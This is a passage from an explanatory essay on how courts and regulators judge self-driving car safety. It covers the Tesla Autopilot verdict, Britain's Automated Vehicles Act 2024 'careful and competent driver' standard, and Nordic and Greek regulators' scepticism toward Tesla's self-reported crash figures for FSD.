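The jury had to decide whether a defect in this car, or a failure to warn its driver, contributed to this death, not whether Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes. Similarly, a drug company can't escape liability for a contaminated batch by showing that its drug saves lives. Tesla's worry about innovation deserves more weight on the size of the award. Tesla's one-third share is much like the partial liability that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggested as a way to keep carmakers both careful and in business. But the punitive damages are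 nearly five times that share, and awards that large could deter companies from selling systems that help on balance. They could also push companies to restrict such systems to the roads they were built for, as the plaintiffs argued Tesla should have done with Autopilot.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to draw up safety principles for self-driving cars. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without those vehicles.

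The first aim is stricter than the German commission's positive risk balance, because average human driving includes drunk and reckless driving. In the earlier example, where a tenth of drivers are reckless, a car would have to be 44% safer than average to meet the first aim. Like Lundgren's argument, the second aim compares Britain's roads with self-driving cars to the roads it would have without them, including any improvements that people's own cars would have brought.

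This standard applies only to vehicles that drive themselves without a person monitoring them, so it doesn't cover FSD (Supervised). Tesla also couldn't use its supervised record to meet the standard, because that record measures software and a driver working together. This is true even though the 49% reduction in major collisions that remained after adjusting for roads is higher than 44%.

The phrase "careful and competent" comes from the law on careless driving, where courts apply it to what a driver did in a particular situation. There is no reliable crash rate for such drivers, so British officials will probably have to judge a car's behaviour in the same way and use crash rates as a check. The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself when it can't, and for a company to give false safety information about an authorised vehicle.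 Rules like these would make it easier to settle both Tesla's dispute in California and the senators' complaint about its statistics.

### How much a crash rate counts

None of these bodies treats a crash statistic as sufficient. Greece came closest when a regulator there justified plans to approve FSD by citing data "from the other side of the Atlantic" that showed a very significant drop in accidents. The transport ministry wouldn't say whether the data were Tesla's.

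Sweden's Transport Agency treats crash rates as relevant. Its investigator Anders Eriksson said the agency would judge the overall evidence and "look beyond headline figures". Crash rates are also relevant under British law, because a government can hardly show that roads have become safer without counting crashes. Under Article 39, crash rates could help to prove equivalence, but only if they were compared with those of systems that follow the rule.

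Average safety was largely irrelevant to the California judge and the Florida jury, as it is to the Swedish objection to software that breaks the speed limit. NHTSA is a less clear case. It compared crash rates in its 2017 report on Autosteer, but more recently it has looked for patterns of failure.

Tesla's figures have had more influence through its customers. One Norwegian owner wrote to regulators that refusing FSD could lead to deaths the technology would have prevented. Others cited the safety report and claimed FSD could cut accidents by up to 90%. Stein-Helge Mundal of the Norwegian Public Roads Administration answered that Tesla's figures are "self-produced" and hard to match with official accident statistics. He also complained to Tesla about the effort of replying to "misled consumers". Komusanac, the policy manager who later sent Swedish officials the figure of 32,000 lives, apologised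 and wrote that such emails "are usually not helpful for the approval process".
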